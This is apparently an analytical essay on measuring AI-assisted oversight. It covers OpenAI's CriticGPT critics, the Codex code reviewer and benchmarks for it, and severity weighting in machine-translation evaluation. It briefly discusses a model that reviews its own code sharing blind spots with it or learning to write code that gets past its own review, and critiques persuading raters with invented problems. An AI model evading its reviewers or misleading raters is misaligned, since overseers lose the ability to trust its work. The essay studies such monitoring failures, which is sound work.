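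McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which point on the curve is best for raters in RLHF. Finding out would take a separate round of RLHF at each setting, which they considered too expensive. OpenAI faced the same trade-off with a later code reviewer, after deciding that CriticGPT was not suitable for deployment. A developer who goes by the catch rate should always choose the highest λ unless there is some way to penalize false claims.

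### Better judgment or more suspicion

The same ambiguity affects the overseer's verdicts. Someone who reads a list of alleged bugs may get better at telling good programs from bad ones, or may just reject more programs. Applying the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), to the overseer's verdicts can separate the two. Suppose an overseer rejects 60% of the bad programs and 10% of the good ones when working alone, and 75% and 22% with a critic.

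- without the critic: d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53
- with the critic: d′ = 0.67 − (−0.77) = 1.45 (before rounding the z values)

The catch rate rose by 15 points, but sensitivity fell slightly. The table adds a third case, in which the overseer has no critic but becomes strict enough to reject 22% of good programs.

| Overseer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy if half the programs are bad |
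|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 75.0% |
| With the critic | 75% | 22% | 1.45 | 76.5% |
| Alone but stricter | 78% | 22% | 1.53 | 77.8% |

Accuracy also improves with the critic, because the overseer had been too lenient for a test in which half the programs were bad, and the critic led them to reject more. But telling the overseer to be stricter would have worked better, without the need for a critic. If only 5% of programs were bad, the same shift toward rejection would lower accuracy from 88.5% to about 78%.

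A difference of 0.09 in d′ is too small for a normal experiment to detect. With 100 good and 100 bad programs in each condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.29. It would take around 4,000 of each per condition to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. A smaller experiment would suggest that the critic had made the overseer stricter, but would give no evidence that it had made them more discerning. The formula also assumes that good and bad programs vary equally in how suspicious they look. If they don't, d′ can change when the overseer only becomes stricter.

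Nobody can calculate d′ from CriticGPT's main results, because both test sets contained only programs with known bugs. OpenAI counted invented problems, but only in critiques of faulty code, where an overseer who rejects a program because of an invented problem still reaches the right verdict. The verdict is wrong when a critic invents a problem in a correct program and the overseer believes it. CriticGPT may have been prone to inventing such problems, since it trained mostly on faulty code and the search step made it comment on at least one quoted passage. A test would need to include correct programs and have people accept or reject every program.

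### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT without the search step on a large number of answers that a rater had called flawless. Most of these answers contained no code, so they were unlike the critic's training material. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor indicated that the critique described a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

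The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% apparently covers flawless-rated answers in general, so the two figures don't show that critiques made people four times as good at finding serious problems. Suppose the critic reported problems in a quarter of the answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway. Those answers would be 6% of the total and 24% of the flagged ones, even if reading the critiques changed nobody's verdict.

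The critic would still be useful in that scenario, because OpenAI could use it to choose which answers to send for a second look. McAleese and colleagues found some support for this use, since giving priority to answers with highly scored critiques increased the chance of finding a problem. But helping to choose what people check is different from helping them check it better. The paper doesn't give the share of answers that the critic flagged, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from selection.

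Whatever remains could be discovery or persuasion. A contractor may have overlooked a factual error until the critique pointed it out, or may have marked down a good answer because the critique sounded right. These answers had no ground truth beyond raters' opinions, and both cases count toward the 24%. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, so persuasion did happen, but OpenAI doesn't say how often. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that misleading critiques of good answers may look just like good critiques of poor ones.

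A better experiment would remove the difference in selection by using only answers that the critic had flagged and randomly assigning half of the raters to see the critique. Experts who had not seen the critiques could then establish which answers were really faulty. Comparing the two groups of raters would show whether critiques helped them discover more of the faulty answers and whether critiques persuaded them to mark down more of the sound ones.

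### Choosing the correct program

Before settling on counts of flaws, Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how accurately raters compared answers, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as ground truth. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, but critiques written by the model produced only small improvements that were within the noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed much more effort and labeling to show an effect. So the model helped people find 50% more flaws but had no clear effect on which answer they judged to be better. The five unassisted people may also have missed the same flaws, in which case a rater who noticed those flaws with the help of a critique would have been marked wrong.

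The competition-programming experiment described earlier had firmer ground truth. Contractors had to pick the working solution from a pair, and official tests had shown which one worked.

Having people choose between two programs has an advantage over having them accept or reject one. A contractor who becomes more suspicious of everything gains nothing, because exactly one of the two programs is right. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the expected share of correct choices depends only on sensitivity:

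share correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the normal curve back into a percentage. The overseer in the example above would choose correctly 86% of the time alone and 85% of the time with the critic, so the critic's apparent benefit would disappear.

In OpenAI's experiment, the critiques had a small positive effect that was not statistically significant. McAleese and colleagues report that the critics could not spot the bugs in the failed solutions, so the contractors were not ignoring bugs that the critics had caught. The high catch rate came from bugs that people had planted in answers to ordinary requests, and it evidently did not carry over to these natural errors on very hard problems.

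The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, so they had plenty of room to improve. McAleese and colleagues therefore thought the same experiment could show a benefit if the critics were capable enough.

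## OpenAI's code reviewer: weighing caught bugs against false alarms

By late 2025, OpenAI had a successor to CriticGPT in everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that is part of Codex, the company's programming agent. It checks pull requests, proposed changes to a shared codebase that somebody normally reviews before merging. It can search the whole codebase and run the code, whereas CriticGPT worked on one short program at a time. Its comments go to developers who are busy with their own work and can ignore them, rather than to paid raters. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as the company's own.

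Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Suppose a reviewer reports 80% of bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only 40% of its comments. They would learn of 32% of the bugs, compared with 54% if the reviewer reported only 60% of bugs but they read 90% of its comments. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) offers some evidence of this behavior, reporting that engineers at Datadog, a software monitoring company, ignored earlier AI reviewers whose comments they found shallow or noisy. The report is a customer story, and OpenAI sells a competing reviewer, but the behavior it describes is unsurprising.

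Developers can adjust the balance by telling the model to report everything it finds or only bugs that are certain to break something. Access to the codebase and special training improved both precision and recall. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) explains that OpenAI measured the improvement by having experienced engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They rated correctness and importance separately, so a true but trivial comment did not count as a full success. But Trębacz (2025) said in a talk about the project that even these engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own.

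### When a comment is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the expected value of a comment. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the extra damage from a false alarm:

expected value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

The developer pays V either way, since nobody knows in advance which comments are right. A comment is worth showing when its expected value is above zero, which means p × (S + F) must be greater than V + F, or

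p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

OpenAI's post gives no figures for the burden of checking comments or dealing with false alarms. For illustration, suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15.

| Time the bug would cost if missed | Minimum chance of being right | False alarms per real bug at that minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 3% | 30 |
| 60 minutes | 27% | about 3 |
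| 10 minutes | 80% | 1 for every 4 real bugs |
| 5 minutes | 100% | none |

No single precision target suits all of these bugs. A developer who demanded 80% confidence for every comment would suppress a warning with an even chance of preventing a 600-minute bug, even though that warning would save 287.5 minutes on average. A developer who accepted 3% confidence for every comment would get many doubtful comments about minor bugs. And if a bug would take up less time than checking the reviewer's comment, reporting it wastes time even if the comment is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues make this point about typos in the comments of a personal research notebook.

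Checking can take much longer than 5 minutes. Trębacz described dismissing comments from Codex as wrong, then finding after an hour of investigation that they were right. With V at 60 minutes, the threshold for a 600-minute bug rises from 3% to 12%, and a bug that would waste less than an hour is never worth reporting. A critic that explains how to reproduce a bug makes checking faster, so it could be more useful than another with the same precision and recall.

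The first row of the table also shows a weakness in the formula. By the formula, thirty false alarms for each real bug would break even, but few developers would still be reading the comments by the thirtieth. The formula values each comment separately, even though a false alarm does more or less damage depending on how many came before it. F ought to include the harm from real warnings that people later ignore, but nobody seems to have measured it.

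In practice, OpenAI uses a cutoff based on severity. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, Codex grades the issues it finds and posts only the top two levels, P0 and P1, on GitHub. A team can change what counts, for example by telling Codex to treat typos in documentation as P1. The cutoff is a sensible approximation to the formula, which sets the lowest thresholds for the most severe bugs. But Codex still has to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right, and if it fails to recognize a severe bug as severe, it won't post the comment.

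### Why training needs a different balance

Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same reviewer to train a model that writes code. Automated checks score the model's code during training and no person reads their complaints, so V is close to zero. A false alarm lowers the score of one good program among many, while a miss rewards bad code. If V is zero and F is equivalent to one minute, a complaint about a 10-minute bug is worth counting if it has at least a 9% chance of being right, compared with 80% for the developer in the table. OpenAI therefore lets its training checks be oversensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the developer intended.

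False alarms do this little harm only if they are scattered. If a check always flags the same harmless habit, the model will learn to avoid it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that its code could become overly cautious or stylized. CriticGPT's use fell somewhere between code review and training, because raters had to read its critiques but their verdicts also went into training.

### F1 and the wrong reviewer

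Developers often want one number for comparing reviewers, and the usual choice is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In terms of counts, F1 equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). It is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a reviewer can't get a good score by flagging everything. But a false alarm lowers F1 as much as a miss does, and all misses count equally.

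Suppose a set of pull requests contains 10 severe bugs that would each take up 600 minutes and 40 minor ones that would each take up 10 minutes. V is still 5 minutes and F is still 15 minutes.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bugs found (of 10) | 4 | 9 |
| Minor bugs found (of 40) | 32 | 11 |
| False alarms | 9 | 20 |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Recall | 72% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
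| Time saved by bugs found | 2,720 min | 5,510 min |
| Time spent checking all comments | 225 min | 200 min |
| Extra time lost to false alarms | 135 min | 300 min |
| Net time saved | 2,360 min | 5,010 min |

Reviewer A has higher precision, recall and F1, but reviewer B saves more than twice as much time. The 600 minutes assumed for each severe bug is a guess, but B would still save more time with any figure above 70. The bigger worry is that B's false alarms could lead developers to ignore its comments. If they read all of A's comments but only a random share of B's, B would still save more time as long as that share was at least 47%.

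A common variant, F2, gives misses more weight than false alarms. It doesn't help here because A also misses fewer bugs in total, and scores 0.73 to B's 0.42. The weight given to each bug has to change instead.

A similar reversal occurred in a real comparison. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 100 small programs with planted bugs and 50 real bug-fix pull requests. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on F1, by 0.365 to 0.343, and the paper recommends using smaller models. But when findings were weighted by severity (4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low), Sonnet led by 0.543 to 0.485. Sonnet made fewer comments, and they were more often correct. The ranking changed even though these weights count a critical bug only eight times as much as a low one, compared with 60 times in the example above.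 Machine translation researchers have severity scales for experts to apply, which the next section covers.

In the same study, Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones, so scores on planted bugs may overstate how well a model finds real ones. Some of that drop may come from the answer key, which Kumar and colleagues extracted automatically from the fixes, but the real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones.

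### Benchmarks built from bugs that somebody later fixed

Several benchmarks from 2026 use real bugs instead of planted ones. The researchers find a bug that developers fixed, trace it to the pull request that introduced it, and test whether an AI reviewer would have caught it there.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 such pull requests and measured the share of known bugs each reviewer found and the share of its comments that were useful. For Google's Gemini Code Assist, 78.0% of comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that only asked its developers whether the comments were useful would probably have been satisfied. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. One of them, based on GPT-5.2 with a step for revising its own review, found 45.8% of the high-severity bugs and 27.0% of the medium ones, so its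 overall rate understated its performance on the more serious bugs, though an AI model had assigned the severity grades. The usefulness scores also depended on the judge. Three AI judges mostly agreed on which reviewer was better but not on how good it was, and pairwise agreement among three expert developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 500 that were found afterward. The second group is especially relevant to oversight because human reviewers had missed those bugs. A bug counted as caught only if it appeared among the AI reviewer's top five comments. This limits the time lost to false alarms, since five false comments waste at most 100 minutes by the estimate used above. The best system, built on Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6%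 of the first group and 64.2% of the second. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The odds of catching a severe bug were about 1.9 times those of catching a less severe one, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change.

The paper also estimates that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, which is the 50% that people had caught plus 64.2% of the rest. But the 50% comes from a test set built with equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed, and the set leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The estimate also assumes that developers would act on every correct comment. Like the CriticGPT test sets, this one contained only faulty code, so it can't be used to measure how often the reviewer would object to sound code.

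Precision is harder to measure, because lists of known bugs are incomplete. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents search 20 codebases for bugs and compared their findings with the 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. By that measure, no agent's precision was above 8.1%. But when a panel of AI models tried to demonstrate each bug in a sample of the findings, it judged about 85% of them valid. Where the panel and a human grader both reached a verdict, they agreed 93% of the time.

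The 85% is the better estimate of *p*, because a comment can be correct even if nobody fixes the bug. The 8% is a low estimate of the share of bugs that maintainers care enough about to fix, and reading it as precision would make the agents look nearly useless rather than excellent. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Comments on those bugs are correct, but their S in the cost formula may be close to zero.

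### What an acted-on rate measures

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in everyday use, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is good evidence that people read the comments and often find them worth acting on, which was OpenAI's reason for favoring precision. If the comments they acted on were all correct and the rest were all false alarms, then under the example figures the average fix would have to save at least 23 minutes for the reviewer to save as much time as it takes up. The 52.7% figure doesn't show whether fixes saved that much.

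The rate also counts a wrong comment as a success if the developer changes the code to follow it, while a correct comment counts against the reviewer if the developer dismisses it, as Trębacz nearly did. Codex often helped write the changes, so developers could comply without much thought. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 AI review comments on GitHub and found that the strongest predictor of a comment being resolved was whether it came with suggested code. A company could probably raise its acted-on rate by making comments easier to accept, without making them more accurate.

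Even when a comment is right, changing the code may not fix the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. After a reviewer complains that it accepts −3, the developer adds a check for negative numbers, but the function still accepts zero. In artificial revision histories, a rule that treated a concern as resolved once the commented lines had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. Alenezi built those histories to contain partial repairs and relapses, so the rate in real projects may be much lower.

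Ranking reviewers by the share of their comments that people act on can also give a poor ranking. Cynthia and colleagues sorted comments by subject and counted one as resolved when somebody marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. The last column here comes from multiplying their figures.

| Reviewer | Comments marked resolved | Resolved comments about functional defects, per 100 comments |
|---|---|---|
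| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 13 |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 59 |
| Codex | 54.8% | 49 |

Copilot leads by a comfortable margin, but many of its resolved comments concerned documentation or alternative ways to write the code, which may be easier to accept than a claim that the program is broken. The last column isn't a reliable ranking either, because the three tools worked on different pull requests and an AI model sorted the comments. Unresolved comments aren't necessarily bad. In 114 of 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved, while in 67 the developer explained that it was incorrect.

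The choice of which comments to include can change the result further. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, found that developers accepted 36.4% of comments by the review tool CodeRabbit and rejected 56.3%. But they counted only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the total, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. CodeRabbit reports on its website that developers acted on 49.2% of comments in a larger sample, and calls this figure "precision". Developers' reactions alone can't establish that the reported errors were real.

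The same problem affects OpenAI's finding that over 80% of reactions to comments were positive. Developers choose whether to react, and the post doesn't give the share of comments that received a reaction. If 5% did, the positive reactions would cover only about 4% of comments. A quick thumbs-up also records the developer's first impression, before they have spent time checking whether the comment was correct.

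### Reviewing its own code

Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so it could have blind spots that affect both tasks. It could also learn to write code that gets past its own review. To look for these problems, Trębacz and colleagues compared how often developers acted on the reviewer's comments. Developers acted on 46% of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% of those on human-written ones. OpenAI concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, but acknowledged that the two sets of pull requests differed.

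The 7-point gap could mean that comments on AI-written code were more often wrong, that the bugs were less important, or that developers cared less about code they hadn't written. More importantly, the acted-on rate could stay the same even if the reviewer started missing half of the bugs it used to catch. Suppose it comments on 60 real bugs and developers fix 32 of them, a rate of 53%. If it later misses half of these bugs at random, it comments on 30 and developers fix 16, which is still 53%. Codex commented on only 36% of the pull requests it had written, and the acted-on rate doesn't cover the other 64%. Some of those were presumably fine, but others may have contained bugs that neither the writer nor the reviewer could recognize.

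In a second experiment, with more worrying results, Trębacz and colleagues varied how much computation the reviewer could use and measured how many previously confirmed bugs it found. It found fewer in AI-written code than in human-written code, and its performance on AI-written code fell faster as they reduced the computation. Unlike the share of the reviewer's comments that developers act on, this test can reveal bugs the reviewer missed, but only ones that people had already identified.

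A review that finds no bugs can also do harm. Trębacz said that some people had begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI recommends Codex as an addition to human review, not a replacement for it, but companies may use such tools to replace human reviewers anyway. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. At such a company, any estimate of the AI reviewer's benefit has to account for the bugs that the missing human reviewers would have caught.

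### Bugs after the merge

Outcomes after a merge are better evidence of whether oversight worked. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure and no comparison group. The models that write code were also improving, so the reviewer may account for only part of the decline. At the company that doubled its output, reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts per pull request fell about 22%. This is some evidence against a collapse in quality, although developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem.

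Datadog tested Codex on old pull requests that human reviewers had approved and that had contributed to real incidents. It asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference, and they said yes in more than 10 cases, or about 22%. The test selects well for severity, since each bug had done actual damage. But the engineers already knew what had gone wrong, which makes a relevant comment look more convincing than it would have during the original review. OpenAI's account also doesn't include a count of false alarms on harmless pull requests.

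Reading the comments also takes time. After projects adopted Copilot's reviewer, their maintainers reviewed about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). To estimate the net benefit, a company could randomly turn off the AI reviewer for some lower-risk pull requests, then compare them with the other lower-risk ones on review time and the cost of bugs found over the next several months.

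OpenAI's newer figures measure how often Codex catches particular kinds of problem. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, July 2026) describes a feature that lets teams write rules for their own codebase, such as which names must not change because other programs depend on them. In OpenAI's main test, Codex found 98% of the problems it was required to find when it had the rules and 58.3% when it didn't. The tests also included safe changes that Codex should leave alone, and Srikanth warns that broad rules easily create noise, but the post gives no false-alarm rate. Srikanth also reports that weekly pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, leaving reviewers less time for each one.

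## Machine translation: weighting errors by severity

Translation researchers have graded errors by severity for more than a decade, and their results show how much a ranking can depend on the weights given to errors. Some errors ruin a text, while others, such as a missing comma, rarely do any harm. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a math problem whose Slovenian translation turned feet into meters, so the calculation no longer worked.

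The best-known way to grade such errors is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework developed in two EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. An expert compares the translation with the original, highlights each error, and gives it a type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. A formula then adds up the weights of the errors, so a lower total is better.

### The weights that became standard

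The usual weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), in which professional translators marked errors in entries to the 2020 contest of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Major errors could confuse or mislead the reader, for example by significantly changing the meaning. Minor errors were noticeable but left the meaning intact.

| Error | Weight |
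|---|---|
| Segment too garbled for individual errors to be identified | 25 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Matter of taste | 0 |

Translators marked at most the five worst errors in each segment of one or more sentences. Segment scores therefore ran from 0 to 25, and Freitag and colleagues averaged them over three translators.

The researchers chose the weight of 5 for major errors on statistical grounds. Keeping minor errors at 1, they tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and checked how stable the ranking of systems was when they resampled the data. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This is a sensible way to rank systems, but it doesn't measure how much harm a major error does to a reader. They weighted punctuation errors at 0.1 because software can easily fix them and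 professional translators tend to treat them as insignificant.

The new rankings differed sharply from WMT's. For English to German, WMT's raters had ranked one of the three human translations last among ten entries, while the experts' error marks placed all three at the top. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but the experts' marks placed it second of ten. The raters' expertise probably explains more of the difference than the error marking does. Freitag and colleagues also asked a separate group of professional translators to score translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. Their scores also placed the human translations first, and ranked the other systems in mostly the same order as MQM.

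### Simpler schemes

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive and hard to find for many languages. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Error Span Annotation* (2024). Annotators highlight errors and mark them as major or minor without naming a type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The final ranking uses that score, and the highlighting is mainly meant to make annotators notice the errors before scoring.

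Kocmi and colleagues objected that the weighted sum grows with the length of the text. If a passage with two major errors appears twice in a document, the penalty rises from 10 to 20 although the quality is the same. Their method and a fresh round of MQM each ordered 94.9% of pairs of systems the same way as the original expert MQM ratings. Agreement was lower when they ignored the annotators' overall scores and applied the 5-to-1 formula to the same annotators' highlights, so the annotators were apparently taking account of something that the formula missed.

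WMT has largely switched to this method. In 2025, it used MQM for only two of the language pairs that people evaluated (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). In the 2026 evaluation, annotators highlighted 561,481 errors across 48 systems and marked 49.1% of them as major, but recorded no error types (*In the Blind*, 2026).

Several of WMT's organizers have also tested a version in which annotators see translations of the same text side by side. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), showing three at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, down from 20. But annotators highlighted fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may have come from less thorough reading.

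### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose translation X has 2 major errors and 5 minor ones, and translation Y has 1 major error and 9 minor ones. If a minor error counts as 1 and a major error as *w*, X scores 2*w* + 5 and Y scores *w* + 9. Y is better only if *w* is greater than 4.

| Weight of a major error | X | Y | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | X |
| 3 | 11 | 12 | X |
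| 4 | 13 | 13 | tie |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | Y |
| 10 | 25 | 19 | Y |

Y scores one point better at the standard weight of 5 but one point worse at a weight of 3, and nobody has shown that 5 is more accurate than 3. The break-even weight is the number of extra minor errors divided by the number of major errors avoided, which here is 4 ÷ 1 = 4.

Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect whether humans rank above machines. In the 2021 English–German results, every human translation had fewer major errors and fewer minor errors than every machine translation, so any positive weights would have ranked the human translations first.

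The human translation had no such lead in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen professional translators annotated English–Russian translations, grading each error from 1 to 5 because the researchers considered the categories "major" and "minor" too coarse. The translators also scored each segment for accuracy and fluency. The table shows the top three of eight entries under three ways of scoring the same annotations. Dubformer and Claude 3.5 are AI systems.

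| Scoring rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of accuracy and fluency scores (higher is better) | Human, 83.9 | Dubformer, 83.9 | Claude 3.5, 80.6 |
| Grades 4–5 count as 5, grades 2–3 as 1 (lower is better) | Dubformer, 8.2 | Claude 3.5, 9.3 | Human, 9.4 |
| Sum of all severity grades (lower is better) | Dubformer, 11.3 | Human, 12.2 | Claude 3.5, 12.6 |

The human translation was the most fluent but only third in accuracy. Errors that affected meaning averaged a grade of 3.9, compared with 2.7 for other errors, so the 5-to-1 rule mostly penalizes inaccuracy. Choosing a weight for major errors therefore also determines how much style matters. The gaps were small, and under the last rule the differences among these three were not statistically significant.

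### Where weights could come from

Most researchers take their weights from convention, but the convention varies. The MQM standard originally recommended 1 for minor errors, 10 for major ones and 100 for critical ones. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) gives MQM's weights as 1, 5 and 10, and *LQM* (2026) gives them as 1, 5 and 25. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical grade because its definition often depends on the use of the text, and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively.

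Another option is to ask people who use the translations how many minor errors they would accept to avoid one major error. A researcher could get similar information from the overall 0–100 scores by fitting a regression to see how many points annotators take off for each kind of error. But translators may care about awkward phrasing that readers would hardly notice. Zouhar and colleagues tied their scale to the work needed to fix the translation. A score of 85 or above means the translation needs little or no proofreading, and a score of 20 or below means somebody has to translate the text again.

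Weights could also come from measured harm, as with the estimates in minutes for OpenAI's code reviewer. Thellmann and colleagues studied test questions that software had translated from English into other European languages. After adjusting for whether a model could answer the English original, they found that models were about 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained an error. They recorded whether errors were major or minor, but this analysis only compared translations with and without errors. A further analysis could estimate the effects of major and minor errors separately. If a major error lowered accuracy by 10 points and a minor one by 2, a major error would count as five minor ones for this purpose. That weight might be far too low for the instructions on a medicine bottle. The study was also observational, so the drop may arise because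 passages that are hard to translate are also harder to answer questions about.

None of these methods gives a precise weight, so researchers should publish the number of errors at each severity and the break-even weight. Readers can then apply their own weights. "Y is better if a major error counts more than four times as much as a minor one" is more informative than a score of 14 against 15. Readers don't need to agree on an exact weight if the result holds for every weight from 2 to 50.

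### Errors too severe to average away

A weighted average allows many good results to make up for a terrible one. Under the 2021 weights, a system that garbles one segment in 25 and translates the rest perfectly has the same average penalty, 1, as a system that makes one minor error in every segment. The first system could do far more damage if the garbled segment is a warning.

The opposite problem occurs when many small errors add up to the same score as a severe one. *AI Native Asset Intelligence* (2026), which scores how exposed computer systems are to attack, found that evenly spaced weights gave high scores to systems with many trivial faults and no serious ones. It recommends a steeper scale and a cap on the total. But a cap also hides differences among the worst cases. In the 2021 scheme, a segment with five major errors gets the same score as one with nine.

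One solution is to count catastrophic errors separately and set a limit on them, but this is only useful if the overseer recognizes those errors. WMT25 applied a rule of this kind to individual translations by telling annotators to give zero to any text in the wrong language or regional variety. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) estimates that 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Human annotators consistently gave these zero, but four language models with the same instruction gave them high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

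Some people would object that a separate limit only hides the weight. Suppose a hospital compares two systems on 10,000 leaflets. System A makes 1 dangerous dosage error and 6,000 minor errors, while system B makes 3 dangerous errors and 1,000 minor ones. If the hospital chooses A based on these numbers, it is treating a dangerous error as at least 2,500 times as bad as a minor one (5,000 ÷ 2), even if nobody writes that weight down. If it refused to trade one kind of error against the other, it would have to accept barely readable leaflets to prevent one dangerous error in ten million.

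The objection is right about decisions, but a separate count of catastrophic errors is still useful. People who disagree about how much weight to give these errors can all use the count, and a limit on their rate offers some protection if the chosen weight is much too low. A reasonable approach is to set that limit first, then use explicit weights to choose among the systems that meet it.

### The uncertainty of rare-error rates

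Severe errors are usually rare, so estimates of how often overseers miss them are imprecise. Suppose an overseer checks 30 outputs with severe errors and catches every one. The true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, since an overseer who missed 9.5% of severe errors would catch all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). For *n* errors and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, so researchers would need about 300 severe errors with no misses to show that the rate is below 1%. If one output in 200 contained a severe error, they would need about 60,000 outputs to find that many.

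Comparisons are even harder. Overseers might miss 3 of 30 severe errors without a critic and none of another 30 with one, but a gap at least that large would appear about 24% of the time even if the critic made no difference. Researchers can enlarge the sample by planting additional severe errors, but this has the drawbacks seen in the CriticGPT experiments.

Large weights make this uncertainty worse. Suppose a test finds 3 severe errors and 200 minor ones, all independent. If each severe error counts as much as 5 minor ones, the total penalty is 215, with a standard error of about 17. With a weight of 100, the penalty is 500 and the standard error is about 174, nearly all of it due to the three severe errors. The larger weight may better reflect the harm, but the score then depends mostly on how many severe errors the test happens to find. Reporting the count of severe errors separately,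 with its own interval, shows how uncertain that count is.

### Agreement on severity

Annotators often disagree about what counts as an error and how severe it is. Almaghout and colleagues compared annotators using F1, treating one annotator's marks as correct and scoring the other's against them.

| F1 between human annotators | WMT23 (MQM) | WMT25 (error spans) |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.45 |
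| Overlapping error, both say major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping error, both say minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |

If annotators always agreed on severity, the last two rows would average about the same as the first. By a rough calculation from these averages, annotators who marked the same passage agreed on its severity about three-quarters of the time in the 2023 data and 60% in the 2025 data. Guessing between two equally common grades would produce 50% agreement. Most of the disagreement, though, was over whether there was an error at all.

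In the 2023 data, language models came close to human agreement on major errors, where the best scored 0.43, but none scored above 0.17 on minor errors. Inconsistent labels can also make it harder to train automatic checkers. *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that an error detector trained only on human annotations was barely better than the untrained baseline, possibly because the annotations were inconsistent. Its developers instead used annotations from a strong AI judge, which may be more consistent without being more accurate.

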